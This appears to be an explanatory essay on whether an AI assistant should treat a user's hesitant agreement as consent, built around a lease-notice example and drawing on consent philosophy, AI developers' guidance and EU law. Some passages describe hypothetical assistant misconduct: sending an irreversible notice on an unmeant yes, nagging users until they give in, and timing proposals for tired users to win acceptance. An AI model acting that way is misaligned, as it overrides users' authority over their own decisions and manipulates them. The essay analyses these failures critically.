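# Should an AI Assistant Treat a User's Hesitant Agreement as Settled Consent?

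## Hesitant agreement and what an assistant can do with it

Hesitant agreement is a yes weakened by a delay, a condition, a flat tone or a hedge such as "I guess" or "probably". People can often work out what a half-hearted yes means from the speaker's face or from knowing the speaker well. AI assistants now book, cancel, buy and send things for their users, often based on one typed line, so they need a way to handle hesitant agreement.

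In a hypothetical case, an assistant helping a user move house proposes giving notice on the lease at the end of the month. The user answers, "I guess so, yeah." The user can withdraw the notice until it goes out, but not afterwards. In later sessions the assistant will book movers and cancel the utilities, and both steps depend on the notice going ahead.

### What may lie behind the yes

The same four words fit quite different states of mind. Here is what the user might have added, had the assistant been able to hear the rest of the thought:

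| Behind the hesitation | What the user might have added |
|---|---|
| Doubt about facts | "I think the notice period is a month, but I haven't checked." |
| Mixed feelings | "I want the new place and I'll hate leaving this one." |
| An unstated condition | "As long as the new landlord signs first." |
| Politeness | "You've put work into this plan and I don't want to be difficult." |
| Indifference | "This month or next, it's all the same to me." |
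| Fatigue | "That's the twelfth question tonight. Fine." |
| A habit of speech | "I say 'I guess' about everything, including lunch." |

These kinds of hesitation call for different responses. A user who is unsure of the notice period needs a fact, which the assistant may be able to find in the lease without asking anyone. A user with an unstated condition needs to state it, or the notice may go out before there is anywhere to move to. Mixed feelings can persist however much information the user has, since a person can be sad to leave and still be entirely decided. A yes that sounds hesitant because of indifference or habit is still an ordinary yes. Politeness is the worrying case, because the user agrees aloud but would rather not go ahead. Fatigue is awkward because the obvious remedy is to ask a question, and questions are what tired the user out. A user may also hesitate for several of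 these reasons at once, and it takes linguistic evidence to establish how well a listener can tell them apart from wording alone.

Some researchers who use language models to score conversations have had to define what counts as agreement. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026), a paper on training dialogue systems, includes a scoring prompt for a task in which one party tries to persuade another to donate. A promise counts only if it is clear, voluntary and not purely conditional. Considering the idea, requesting information and politely acknowledging the request do not count, and the scorer records any later withdrawal separately. In a bargaining task, both sides must accept the same concrete price, and a vague reference to some price is not enough. The lease example has a similar problem, because a user could agree to give notice without having taken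 in the date.

The persuasion benchmark *A Thousand Faces* (2026) distinguishes leftover uncertainty about something outside the proposal, which does not cancel acceptance, from an unmet condition, which stays in force. So a user who worries about which movers to hire has still agreed to give notice, but a user who is waiting for the new landlord's signature has not agreed yet. The rules also forbid the scorer to infer a change of position from a more agreeable tone, which guards against mistaking politeness for assent. Both papers score persuasion, though, so applying their rules to an assistant is an inference. An assistant can also ask the user what they meant, while a scorer has only the transcript.

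### Permission, preference and plan

A user who says yes may be giving permission, stating a preference, or adopting a plan. Consent is the first of these, permission for an action that would otherwise wrong the person. An assistant that ended someone's tenancy without permission, for example, would wrong that person even if the move turned out well. A preference ranks the options without authorising any of them. A plan commits the user to a course of action that later steps build on.

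In the lease example, a user who replies "I guess so" may be permitting the assistant to send the notice, expressing a preference for this date over a later one, and setting a date around which to arrange the movers and utilities. But a user can easily do one of these without the others. Someone may prefer the end of the month but want to warn a flatmate before the notice goes out. Someone with no preference may be happy for the assistant to send it. Someone else may be set on moving but intend to write to the landlord personally. The hesitation could therefore apply to any part of the reply. The user might be lukewarm about the date but fully willing to have the notice sent, or firmly want to move but be somewhat reluctant to let software end the lease.

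In *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, Rida (2025) argues that under European law a person always does the consenting, and an AI agent's act generally binds that person only within the authority granted, except in cases of apparent authority. Rida describes four levels of delegation. At the lowest, the agent fills a shopping cart or drafts a letter, but nothing goes through without an explicit "yes" from the user. At the second, the agent performs routine, low-stakes tasks alone within limits the user has set, such as a spending cap. At the third, it books, buys and sometimes signs under an authority that outsiders can verify. At the highest, it runs whole chains of transactions across services.

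Rida does not discuss hedged answers, but the levels suggest where they cause trouble. At the lowest level, the assistant needs an explicit yes, and "I guess so, yeah" is a poor example of one. At higher levels, the assistant may treat one lukewarm yes to a plan as consent to arrangements the user never discussed, such as movers and utilities.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's public description of how its models should behave, tries to keep an agreement from being stretched too far by requiring an agreed "scope of autonomy". The scope sets out which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, what side effects are acceptable (such as spending money) and when the assistant must pause for approval. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London and tells the assistant to go ahead and book everything. In the model answer, the assistant still reads the plan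 back, with a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit, and the example ends with it asking whether to start. Had the user replied "I guess so", the assistant would have known exactly what the agreement covered, but not how far the user meant it.

### Five things the assistant can do

1. Act. The assistant sends the notice at the end of the month and treats the matter as a settled decision, meaning one that it acts on and does not raise again unprompted.
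2. Clarify now. "Does that depend on anything, such as signing the new lease?" Clarifying means asking what an agreement covers or depends on, without asking the user to choose again.
3. Ask for the decision again. "Do you want to give notice this month, or wait?" This is a decision demand, a turn in which the assistant asks the user to settle on one option, and here the user has already answered it once.
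4. Act and mark the agreement as tentative. The assistant schedules the notice and records that the yes was hesitant. The agreement is then provisional: the assistant acts on it now and may review it under stated conditions.
5. Return to it later. The assistant leaves the notice alone for the moment and raises it in another session, preferably at a trigger, which is an event that justifies reopening the decision, such as new information or an approaching irreversible step.

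In the lease case, the assistant can draft and schedule the notice without committing the user to anything until the end of the month. Sending it on the last day does commit the user. If the assistant marks the yes as tentative on the 10th but sends the notice on the 30th without saying anything to the user, marking it has made no difference. OpenAI told its models to favour easily reversible actions where possible, and in one example the assistant, asked to delete old promotional emails, offers to archive them instead. The assistant has no comparable option once the landlord has received the notice.

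Marking and returning also depend on memory. Many assistants carry information between sessions through memory consolidation, which condenses a conversation into short stored notes. A note that reads "user agreed to give notice" leaves out the user's hesitation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists "tracking intent over time" among the skills on which trust in more autonomous systems will increasingly depend. In the lease example, this would mean that an assistant canceling the utilities in a later session could still find out how hesitantly the user had agreed to leave.

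### Two errors

When a user agrees hesitantly, an assistant can err by acting on a yes the user did not mean or by reopening a decision the user had already made. If a user planning a move says yes only to be polite, or while still waiting for a signature, and the assistant sends notice on their home, the user has given it up without meaning to. Making a user who had already decided defend the choice does far less harm each time, but it can happen at every step of the move. It may also do more than annoy, since *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), an audit of a career-reflection agent, linked repeated demands to decide with added doubt.

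In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith warn against checking in or asking clarifying questions more than a simple task needs. They also warn against taking actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even on request. They write that Claude should ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity" and should not assume too much about what the user "really" wants. This guidance is sensible, but it doesn't settle the lease case, because people can reasonably disagree about whether "I guess so, yeah" is genuinely ambiguous.

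An assistant can't avoid acting on agreement the user didn't mean simply by asking for confirmation more often. OpenAI pointed out in 2025 that repeated confirmations of trivial actions could train users to confirm everything automatically. An assistant that asks too often would then get more yeses that users didn't mean, and would have less reason to trust a yes about something important, such as a lease.

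### Autonomy and paternalism

Askell and Carlsmith's working definition of user autonomy is the "right to make decisions about things within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns and should then attempt the fix the user's way. Where to live is clearly the user's decision too. But both errors violate autonomy, since sending a notice the user didn't mean to give takes the decision away from them, and nagging treats a decision they have already made as if it did not count.

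The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes it will benefit them. A single follow-up question about the lease barely interferes with the user's liberty. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition that also counts interference with a person's decision-making. Under that definition, an assistant that keeps asking against the user's wishes, for the user's own good, could be paternalistic even if it doesn't block the user's choice.

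An assistant's reason for asking also matters. Asking comes near paternalism when the assistant predicts regret and is trying to improve the user's decision, but not when it can't tell what the user authorised and is trying to find out what they decided. The wording could be the same in both cases.

Even then, philosophers distinguish milder from stronger forms of paternalism. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) describes soft paternalism as the doctrine that interference can be justified only when the person did not choose in a substantially voluntary way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells John Stuart Mill's standard example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge who does not understand the language of those trying to warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to learn whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he knows and still wants to. An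 assistant has an easier job than the bystander at the bridge, because it can tell the user in one sentence that the landlord will not have to accept a withdrawal, and then leave the choice to the user.

OpenAI has since revised its guidance. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company's October 2026 announcement, states that models need to go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand human intentions, while remaining faithful to them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the new passage on regret. The model may help a user reflect before sending an angry email, for example, but must not treat its prediction of the user's eventual choice "as a decision the user has already made". In the lease case, an assistant may not count the hedge as a full yes because it expects the user to accept the move eventually, or hold back the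 notice without telling the user because it expects them to regret moving.

### Where opinions divide

Few authors have argued about hesitant agreement to an AI assistant in so many words. Four views are available all the same, mostly by extension from older arguments about consent and from developers' guidance:

- A yes is final. The assistant sends the notice and does not bring it up again.
- A hesitant yes is not yet consent. The assistant holds the notice until the user agrees more clearly.
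- The assistant should ask again only when the stakes are high. It books cancellable movers on the strength of a hedge and stops before the notice.
- The assistant should act on the yes while keeping it open to revision. It schedules the notice, keeps a record of the hesitation, and reopens the matter if a trigger occurs.

An assistant that asks only when the stakes are high and one that acts provisionally would both check with the user before sending notice on the lease. But if the user can cancel the movers for a small fee, the first assistant would never ask about that booking again, while the second might if the new landlord postponed the start date.

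Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how much a hedge reveals about willingness, how being asked again affects people, and whether any record of the hesitation survives until the session in which it matters. Even if all of that were known, people would still disagree about whether the consequences of a misread yes should fall on the user, who answered vaguely, or on the developer, whose assistant could have asked.

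## The case for treating a yes as final

On this view, the assistant schedules the notice, sends it at the end of the month and never asks the user again whether to move, even though the user's answer was "I guess so, yeah." The user can still withdraw the notice at any point before it goes out, and the assistant can still ask which steps the yes covers. The arguments for this view come from philosophers writing about how people treat each other, so applying them to software is an inference.

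### Whose decision it is

Mill thought nobody was entitled to tell an adult what not to do with their own life for their own benefit. In a passage of *On Liberty* reprinted by the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2024), he argues that the person has the most at stake and knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else. Both reasons apply to the lease. The assistant will not live in either flat and has read only a few messages, whereas the user has met the landlord and seen the new place, and knows what the move will cost.

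A half-hearted decision is still the user's to make. If people lost authority over a choice whenever they felt unsure, they would have little say over big decisions such as moving house, which hardly anyone makes without doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Mill's remark that a person's way of arranging their life is best because it is their own, even if it is not the best in itself. A user who typed "I guess so" already knew about the doubt and said yes anyway, so an assistant that asks again because of it makes them weigh it twice. Anthropic's guidance on user autonomy calls for similar deference.

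Mill objected to compulsion, though, and asking a user a second time doesn't compel them. In *On Liberty*, he wanted people free to act and "stand the consequences", but he denied that this meant taking no interest in one another's well-being. Where harm is possible but not certain, he thought others may warn a person but not restrain them, because only that person can judge whether the risk is worth running. By that standard, the assistant may warn the user about the notice.

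A defender of finality needs later writers to object to the question itself. Cholbi (2016) draws on two of them in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*. Seana Shiffrin argues that paternalism is wrong because one person tries to take over another's agency, which Shiffrin calls an "intrusion into and insult to" that agency. Jonathan Quong emphasises the paternalist's negative judgement that the other person lacks the reasoning or the willpower to choose well. On both accounts, someone can act paternalistically without blocking anything. In an example from LSE's *Identity Threat*, Tina judges herself more competent than Ursula about education and influences Ursula's choice of where to study. Ursula may agree that Tina is the better judge of such things and still resent the influence, because knowing more does not entitle Tina to steer the choice. An assistant that knows more tenancy law than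 its user is in Tina's position.

Philosophers disagree about whether words alone can be paternalistic. Cholbi thinks reasoning with someone is not. Tsai argues that offering reasons can be paternalistic when it comes from distrust of the other person's ability to recognise or weigh them. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017), a reply to Tsai, agrees that such persuasion can be objectionable, but says this is because it goes against the person's will. On Tsai's account, "Are you sure? Moving is a big step" is insulting if the assistant asks it because it assumes hesitant people can't think a move through. On the reply's account, the question becomes objectionable once the user has told the assistant to stop asking.

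A developer who builds an assistant to re-ask hesitant users for their own good might be paternalistic without intending to be, even if it seems odd to accuse the software itself of distrust. Cholbi compares paternalism to cruelty, which people can also commit unintentionally. However, Fox (2019) argues that care and concern make a paternalist less blameworthy, and Cholbi treats paternalism as a strong objection that a large enough benefit can outweigh.

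The argument from the user's authority is good against an assistant that doubts the user's competence, but much weaker against one that can't tell whether the user has agreed. In that case, Mill's point about knowledge even supports asking, because the user knows what they meant and the assistant doesn't. Anyone who defends treating a yes as final therefore has to show that the yes itself settled the matter.

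### What a communicated yes does

*Why Communication is Needed for Consent* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016), a blog post on Tom Dougherty's paper "Yes Means Yes", contrasts two accounts of consent. On the attitudinal account, a person consents by inwardly assenting to an act. On the performative account, they consent by communicating that assent to whoever will carry out the act.

Dougherty defends the performative account by comparing consent, which removes a duty, with promising, which creates one. Suppose Paula lets Tim use her car while she is away, and Tim agrees to water her plants. It would be odd if Tim had to communicate his promise to Paula for it to count, but Paula could consent silently. Promises depend on communication because people rely on them. Paula can leave without worrying only if she knows that Tim has committed to watering the plants and he knows that she knows.

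Consent requires shared knowledge. Dougherty argues, as Smith (2024) explains in *Does morally valid consent require communication?*, that people can hold each other to account over consent only if they share a belief about whether it was given, and that creating this belief takes public behaviour. A chat log fits this account well because the user and the developer can both read the yes.

The account also lets people change their minds in private. Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, describes Harriet, who leaves her scarf at Ian's party, decides it isn't worth fetching, and then changes her mind. Because she never told Ian she was giving it up, she can still claim it. The user of a moving assistant has the same freedom until they answer, which is why a defender of finality can give the answer so much weight.

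Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, accept Dougherty's claim about promises but reject it about consent, which they take to be only an attitude. If they are right, a hesitant yes is only evidence of what the user thinks, and an assistant in doubt has good reason to look for more. The case for finality therefore depends heavily on the performative account.

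Even Dougherty, whom Bolinger quotes in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, says that consent requires an intention as well as words. But the user only has to intend to permit the act, and people can intend that while still having doubts. A user who would privately have picked a later date, but types yes so that the notice can go out, has decided and has said so, and the doubt does not undo the consent. The case is different if the user misread the message before typing yes.

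Bolinger goes further and argues that communication can be enough for consent even without inner assent. In Bolinger's example, Arnold asks Beth for an operation that he does not strictly need but that would probably improve his life. If Beth's permission depended on Arnold's state of mind, nothing he signed or said could assure her that she had it. She might reasonably refuse, and Arnold would lose an operation he wanted. Users of an assistant that doubted every yes would likewise have no way to get it to act.

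Bolinger holds that a person receives permission when someone communicates consent and does not cancel it, unless the recipient's best evidence undermines it. Behaviour can count as communicating consent only if it is publicly known to have that meaning and people can avoid it without undue burden. "I guess so, yeah" arguably meets both conditions, because English speakers know it as a way of agreeing and a user can easily say "not yet" instead.

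These conditions also affect who bears the loss from a mistake. If your flatmate borrows your car after you told them to feel free, you can't complain that they took it without consent, even if you weren't thinking when you spoke. By contrast, a doctor who operates because a nurse wrongly reports having seen the patient sign the form is blameless but still owes the patient compensation, because the patient never signalled consent. If the same reasoning applies to assistants, the user would bear at least part of the loss from a careless yes, and the developer would bear the loss from a yes the assistant had merely inferred.

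Neither philosopher claims that any yes is enough. In "Yes Means Yes", Dougherty argued that all consent requires public behaviour and that high-stakes consent requires communication. Dougherty (2018), in *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence*, adds a duty that holds whichever account of consent is correct. Anyone who needs another person's consent must either refrain from the act or adequately investigate whether that person is willing. How much investigation is adequate depends on the stakes and on how burdensome it is to investigate. An email is enough for borrowing a friend's car, while sex, Dougherty's main subject, requires clear and unambiguous evidence. The duty requires one more check if making it would be no burden.

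Bolinger similarly concludes that nobody may rely on a moderately reliable signal of consent if a much clearer one is easy to get and a mistake would be serious and would mostly harm the person consenting.

This is close to decisive for the lease, because the user could lose their home if the notice is sent by mistake, and the assistant can ask for a clearer yes in one message. The performative account supports treating a yes as final when the user says it plainly and keeps their doubts private. It also supports finality for a hedged yes to movers the user can cancel. It supports finality for a hedged yes to the notice only if the message is still clear despite the hedge, which is a question about language.

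A final yes does not cover everything that follows from it. *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent* (Ichikawa, 2022) reviews a book in which Dougherty asks which acts a given act of consent permits. For example, an assistant can ask about movers the user never discussed without reopening what the user already agreed to.

### Asking again as pressure

Critics of manipulative interface design, often known as dark patterns, call it nagging when software repeats a request until the user gives in. For example, an app may ask to send notifications every time it opens, offer only "Allow" and "Not now", and stop asking the first time the user chooses "Allow".

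Asking repeatedly can turn a yes into a no. Suppose a user is set on moving, but each time the assistant asks, there is a one-in-ten chance that they will say "maybe we should wait, then" just to be done with it. The assistant accepts that answer but asks again after any other. Over five independent rounds, the chance that the user ends up postponing is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent, although no new fact has come up and the user still wants to move. How people really respond would have to be tested, but the example shows how an assistant could steer a user without arguing for anything. An assistant that re-asks hesitant yeses and accepts hesitant noes is biased toward leaving things as they are.

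Article 25(1) of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platform providers from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Article 25(3)(b) concerns "repeatedly requesting that the recipient of the service make a choice" they have already made (quoted from the compliance firm Prighter's copy, *Online interface design and organisation*).

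Article 25(1) of the Digital Services Act prohibits a second request only if it deceives, manipulates or materially impairs choice. DSA Observatory's *Investigation* lists repeated requests among the manipulative practices that Article 25 prohibits, but Article 25(3) only names them as a subject on which the European Commission may issue guidelines. Good intentions are not necessarily a defence, because Recital 67 describes dark patterns as distorting choice "either on purpose or in effect". Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil rights organisation, quotes this recital in a complaint against Meta.

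Article 25 of the Digital Services Act binds only providers of online platforms. The Act defines these as hosting services that store information at a user's request and disseminate it to the public. The encyclopedia article *Digital Services Act* gives social networks, online marketplaces and app stores as examples. The University of Luxembourg's *TikTok Under the DSA* (2026) explains that the Act's duties depend on the type and size of the service. An assistant that helps one person in a private chat does not normally publish anything, so for most assistants Article 25 is only an analogy. An assistant built into a marketplace's interface would be a closer case. Article 25(2) also excludes practices that EU law on unfair commercial practices or data protection already covers.

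The analogy is also loose in substance. A nagging app is usually designed to turn a no into a yes that profits its provider, whereas an assistant helping with a move typically gains nothing if the user stays put. The provision is also about repetition, so it supports a good argument against an assistant that demands a decision at every step of the move, but a poor one against a single question on the day the notice goes out.

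### When the assistant wrote the proposal

Mill's argument is about a person's own choices. In the lease case, the assistant picked the date, worded the proposal and decided what to leave out, and the user replied with four words. A critic could say that treating the yes as final protects the assistant's plan more than the user's decision.

People often consent to proposals that others wrote, and a patient can still consent to surgery when the surgeon drafted the form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's argument that any arrangement of options makes some choices more likely than others. Asking again wouldn't remove that influence, because the assistant would write the follow-up question too.

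Authorship does change how much the assistant owes the user beforehand. A speaker in a University of Oxford (2026) podcast on law and consent points out that people use "consent" both for a bare yes and for a yes given with sufficient freedom, knowledge and capacity. If the proposal never mentioned that the landlord can refuse a withdrawal, the user may have given only a bare yes. Cholbi counts withholding information for someone's own benefit as paternalism, so an assistant that kept quiet to spare the user worry would be acting paternalistically, which treating a yes as final is supposed to prevent. A screen whose only button reads "Sounds good" would fail Bolinger's requirement that people can easily avoid signalling consent.

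Anyone who wants a yes to be final has to hold the assistant's proposals to a strict standard. The assistant should state the date, say when the step becomes irreversible, and make declining as easy as accepting. If it has done all that, the fact that it wrote the proposal is no reason to reopen the decision. If it left out something important, it should supply the missing fact, even if that might change the user's answer.

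### When the user is tired

Late in a long session, people may agree to things just to stop the questions. If any yes counts, an assistant may get more agreement by making proposals late at night. A developer who trained it to maximise accepted proposals could unintentionally teach it to wait until then.

A defender of treating a yes as final can answer that tiredness seldom destroys the capacity to decide. Mill held that people should be warned of danger rather than restrained, except for children, the delirious, and people in "some state of excitement or absorption" that prevents full reflection. Tsai, in *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, reports a common opinion that greater impairment justifies more intervention. The standard cases are intoxication, ignorance and serious psychological disorders. A tired adult planning a move is usually much less impaired than people in these cases.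 Cholbi argues that respect requires deferring to people even when they reason below their best.

It would be better to control when the assistant makes proposals. A developer could, for example, bar it from proposing irreversible steps after an hour of questions. The rule would apply to everyone, so it would not involve judging any particular user. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) defends state paternalism against Quong on similar grounds, arguing that general laws are less likely to stigmatize people because they distinguish less finely between individuals.

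Such a rule removes much of the incentive, but it doesn't address a yes obtained in spite of it. Suppose the assistant did propose the notice at midnight, and the user typed "fine, I guess" and went to bed. A defender of finality can let the notice go out, which ends a tenancy because of an answer the user gave to get out of a conversation. Or they can say that this yes never counted, but then the assistant has to judge from one typed line whether the user was fit to decide, which is very close to the judgement Quong objects to.

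## The case that a hesitant yes is not yet consent

On this view, the assistant drafts the notice but doesn't send it until the user says something clearer than "I guess so, yeah." If the user never does, the tenancy continues. Defenders can add that asking for a clearer answer doesn't reopen the decision, because a user who hasn't consented has left it open. The philosophers they would draw on wrote mostly about sex, injury and the criminal law, so applying their arguments to an assistant that helps people move is an inference.

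### Consent as a state of mind

Dougherty and Bolinger make communication central to consent. On the attitudinal account, by contrast, words only report consent that has already been given. Suppose someone tells a friend to go ahead and borrow a bike. *Defective Normative Powers* (2022) describes the attitudinal account as holding that the permission began when the owner made up their mind, and that the friend needs to hear about it only to know how to act.

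Hurd (2005), in *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, a review of Peter Westen's book *The Logic of Consent*, argues that consent must be a mental state. Consent can make a wrong act right because it is an exercise of autonomy, and people exercise autonomy by choosing, which happens in the mind. Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, identifies the mental state as waiving one's objection to the act. What a person says is evidence of the waiver, and it affects how much blame falls on someone who acts with or without that evidence, but it is not part of the consent itself.

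Hurd thinks that whether a "yes" counts as consent plainly depends on the speaker's state of mind. An umpire's call is different, because it puts a player out whatever the umpire is thinking, even if the call was a bad one. One of Hurd's examples is an old Massachusetts case about a woman who joined a line of newly arrived immigrants getting smallpox vaccinations. She held out her arm without realising she was about to be injected. The doctor had no reason to doubt her, so Hurd excuses him, but still holds that he violated her rights. A user could make the same sort of mistake by typing "I guess so, yeah" while thinking the assistant was only offering to draft the notice.

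Attitudinal theorists therefore separate the question of whether an act wrongs someone from the question of blame, as Bolinger explains. In the lease case, any blame would presumably fall on the developer:

| | The user gave a clear yes | The user gave no clear yes |
|---|---|---|
| **The user had agreed inwardly** | Sending the notice wrongs nobody | Sending it wrongs nobody, but the developer took a blameworthy risk |
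| **The user had not agreed inwardly** | Sending it wrongs the user, but the developer has an excuse | Sending it wrongs the user, and the developer is to blame |

If a hedge makes a yes unclear, an assistant that acts on a hesitant yes is acting without good evidence of consent. Hurd compares people who act without such evidence, but turn out to have had consent, to people guilty of an attempted crime, who "get lucky and in fact do no wrong". So a developer whose assistant sends notices after a hesitant yes can't defend the practice just by pointing out that few users have complained.

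Bolinger objects that, on this view, the assistant might wrong a user even after "Yes, please send it", if the user doesn't mean it. Hurd and Alexander can accept this, because a person who acts on good evidence and turns out to be wrong isn't culpable. Still, a clearer answer can't guarantee that the user consented, though it gives the developer a better excuse if the user didn't.

### Which hesitant users have consented

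Westen lists three attitudes, any of which is enough for consent in the factual sense: wanting the act outright, preferring it under the circumstances, and being indifferent enough to leave it to others. Many users who might type "I guess so, yeah" have one of these attitudes. A user with mixed feelings may still prefer, all things considered, to go, and one who doesn't care which month it is has left the date to the assistant. The assistant would wrong neither user by sending the notice.

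A user who is still waiting for the new landlord's signature hasn't consented yet, but it's harder to say whether one who is mistaken about the notice period has. Alexander holds that consent depends on what the person knows about the act, but calls the question of how much they need to know difficult and undertheorized. Agreement out of politeness is also hard to judge. Someone who would rather lose the flat than seem difficult does, by Westen's list, prefer that the notice go out, even if the preference is odd. More likely, they are agreeing for now and expect to get out of it later, in which case they haven't chosen to send the notice.

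Westen and Hurd disagree about whether giving in counts as consent, which matters when a user agrees out of fatigue. Westen says that a person who gives in to a threat has consented in fact, though not in a way the law should recognise. Hurd prefers to call this acquiescence and to keep the word "consent" for agreement that gives someone else a right. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, had already argued that the right mental state can lack moral force if it results from duress, youth or insanity. A user who says "fine" to stop the questions is under nothing like duress, but they may have acquiesced in ending the conversation without considering that the tenancy would end too.

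On the attitudinal account, then, only some hesitant yeses are consent, and the assistant can't tell from four typed words whether it has one of them. A hedge may even suggest a no, since Kitzinger and Frith found that people commonly refuse with delays and hedges instead of a bare "no".

### Checking that a choice is voluntary

Someone worried about paternalism could accept all this and still object to an assistant that questions a user's agreement. The usual reply starts with an example from Mill's *On Liberty*, in which someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them. Mill says that turning them back doesn't really infringe their liberty, because liberty "consists in doing what one desires" and they don't desire to fall into the river.

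Joel Feinberg developed this soft paternalism, which permits interference only when a choice isn't voluntary enough, in *Harm to Self* (1986), a book about the limits of the criminal law. As Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, a choice falls short of fully voluntary if the person:

- makes it under coercion or duress;
- is mistaken about a fact that matters to it;
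- is in an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking;
- reasons badly in reaching it; or
- doesn't consider it carefully.

Hardly any choice passes all of these, and Feinberg didn't require it to. The more serious and irreversible the possible harm, the more voluntary the choice has to be. By that standard, a distracted yes could be voluntary enough for booking movers but not for giving up a home.

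Feinberg preferred to call this position soft antipaternalism. Stick (1988), reviewing *Harm to Self*, agreed that it is "not really paternalism at all", because it only ensures that a choice is rational, informed and uncoerced. An assistant that asks "You know the landlord can refuse to let you withdraw this?" is helping the user do what they want, unless it keeps asking after they have answered.

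Feinberg's theory also implies that the likelihood of regret is not a reason for an assistant to ask. Arneson gives the example of young adults who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older people tend to regret it. Their later regret doesn't make the choice less voluntary, so a soft paternalist has no grounds to stop them. For the same reason, the fact that people who move in a hurry often regret it doesn't make a user's yes defective.

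Arneson thinks Feinberg was too quick to dismiss people who want no test of voluntariness at all. Feinberg wrote that nonvoluntary choices are the "genuine choices of no one at all", which Arneson considers an exaggeration. A liking for snap decisions may be part of a person's settled character. If a user has always changed flats on a whim, an assistant that insists on careful thought is imposing someone else's way of deciding.

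A hedge is also poor evidence about most of Feinberg's conditions. A user can be confidently wrong about the notice period, and a user who has thought about the move for months can still say "I guess so". If the assistant aims to catch uninformed choices, it should give everyone the important facts, whatever their tone. Mill similarly recommended warning labels for poisons, which he thought the law could require without violating anyone's liberty because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the contents are dangerous. A sentence about withdrawal in the original proposal would likewise warn the user of the notice period, without giving them another question to answer.

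### Rules that require a clear yes

Mill also thought it right that the law often refuses to enforce a contract unless the parties have signed it in front of witnesses, because this creates proof in advance that they really agreed and that nothing made the agreement invalid. A rule that the assistant may send the notice only after an unhedged yes would serve the same purpose, and the assistant would not have to judge how each user felt.

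Article 4(11) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, given through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under its recitals, silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes don't count as consent. Article 7(3) lets people withdraw consent at any time and requires that withdrawing be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful.

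These articles govern the processing of personal data, and only where an organisation relies on consent as its legal basis, which it often doesn't need to do. They might matter if an assistant passed a user's details to a moving company, but they don't determine whether somebody has agreed to end a tenancy. They also don't mention hedges, and a company could argue that "I guess so, yeah" qualifies because it is a statement that leans towards yes. The rule on withdrawing consent is perhaps a more useful model. Until the notice goes out, the assistant can make cancelling as easy as agreeing was, so that a user who typed four words to approve it can type "stop" to call it off. The assistant can't offer that once the landlord has the notice, which is a reason to get a clear answer before sending it.

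Informed consent governs medical treatment and research on human subjects. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguish two senses of the term. In the first, a patient gives informed consent by autonomously authorising a procedure, which means understanding it well enough, acting intentionally and free of anyone else's control, and giving a professional the authority to go ahead. In the second, informed consent is whatever satisfies the rules of a hospital or legal system, such as a signature on the right form. A patient can sign the form while merely going along with the doctor.

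Faden and Beauchamp's distinction is a problem for a developer who wants to rely on a confirmation button. The button would produce a record that satisfies the company's rules, but a user who pressed it because the assistant seemed to know best would have yielded to the plan without authorising it. The user's hedged reply may at least have shown that they were only yielding.

### When the assistant made the proposal

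A user who asks an assistant to send a notice has already shown that they want it sent, but if the assistant suggested it and the user said "I guess so", that reply is the only evidence that they do. Mill thought people should generally be free to give each other advice, but he was unsure about advisers who profit from their advice, as a moving assistant would if it earned a commission from removal companies. Rida argues that under European law, a faulty recommendation can lead to consent by mistake and an interface that pushes the user to click can amount to fraud, so courts will have to look at how the tool helped produce the decision as well as at what it told the user.

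Even a disinterested assistant may decide too much for a user. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) includes tests in which simulated users ask a model to make an important life decision for them and promise to act on the answer. It marks the model down for deciding, because this can reduce the user's "sourcehood", the degree to which people are the source of their own actions. The simulated users had at least asked for a decision, whereas the assistant in the lease case picked the date unprompted.

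*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens when people hand such decisions to an assistant. The study covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Distorted actions are the closest to the lease case. A conversation has the potential to distort actions when the user hands over decisions that depend on their values, for example by asking what to say to a partner and sending the reply word for word.

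Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, and severe potential to distort actions was rarer still. Rates varied widely by subject. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1 percent of those on software development.

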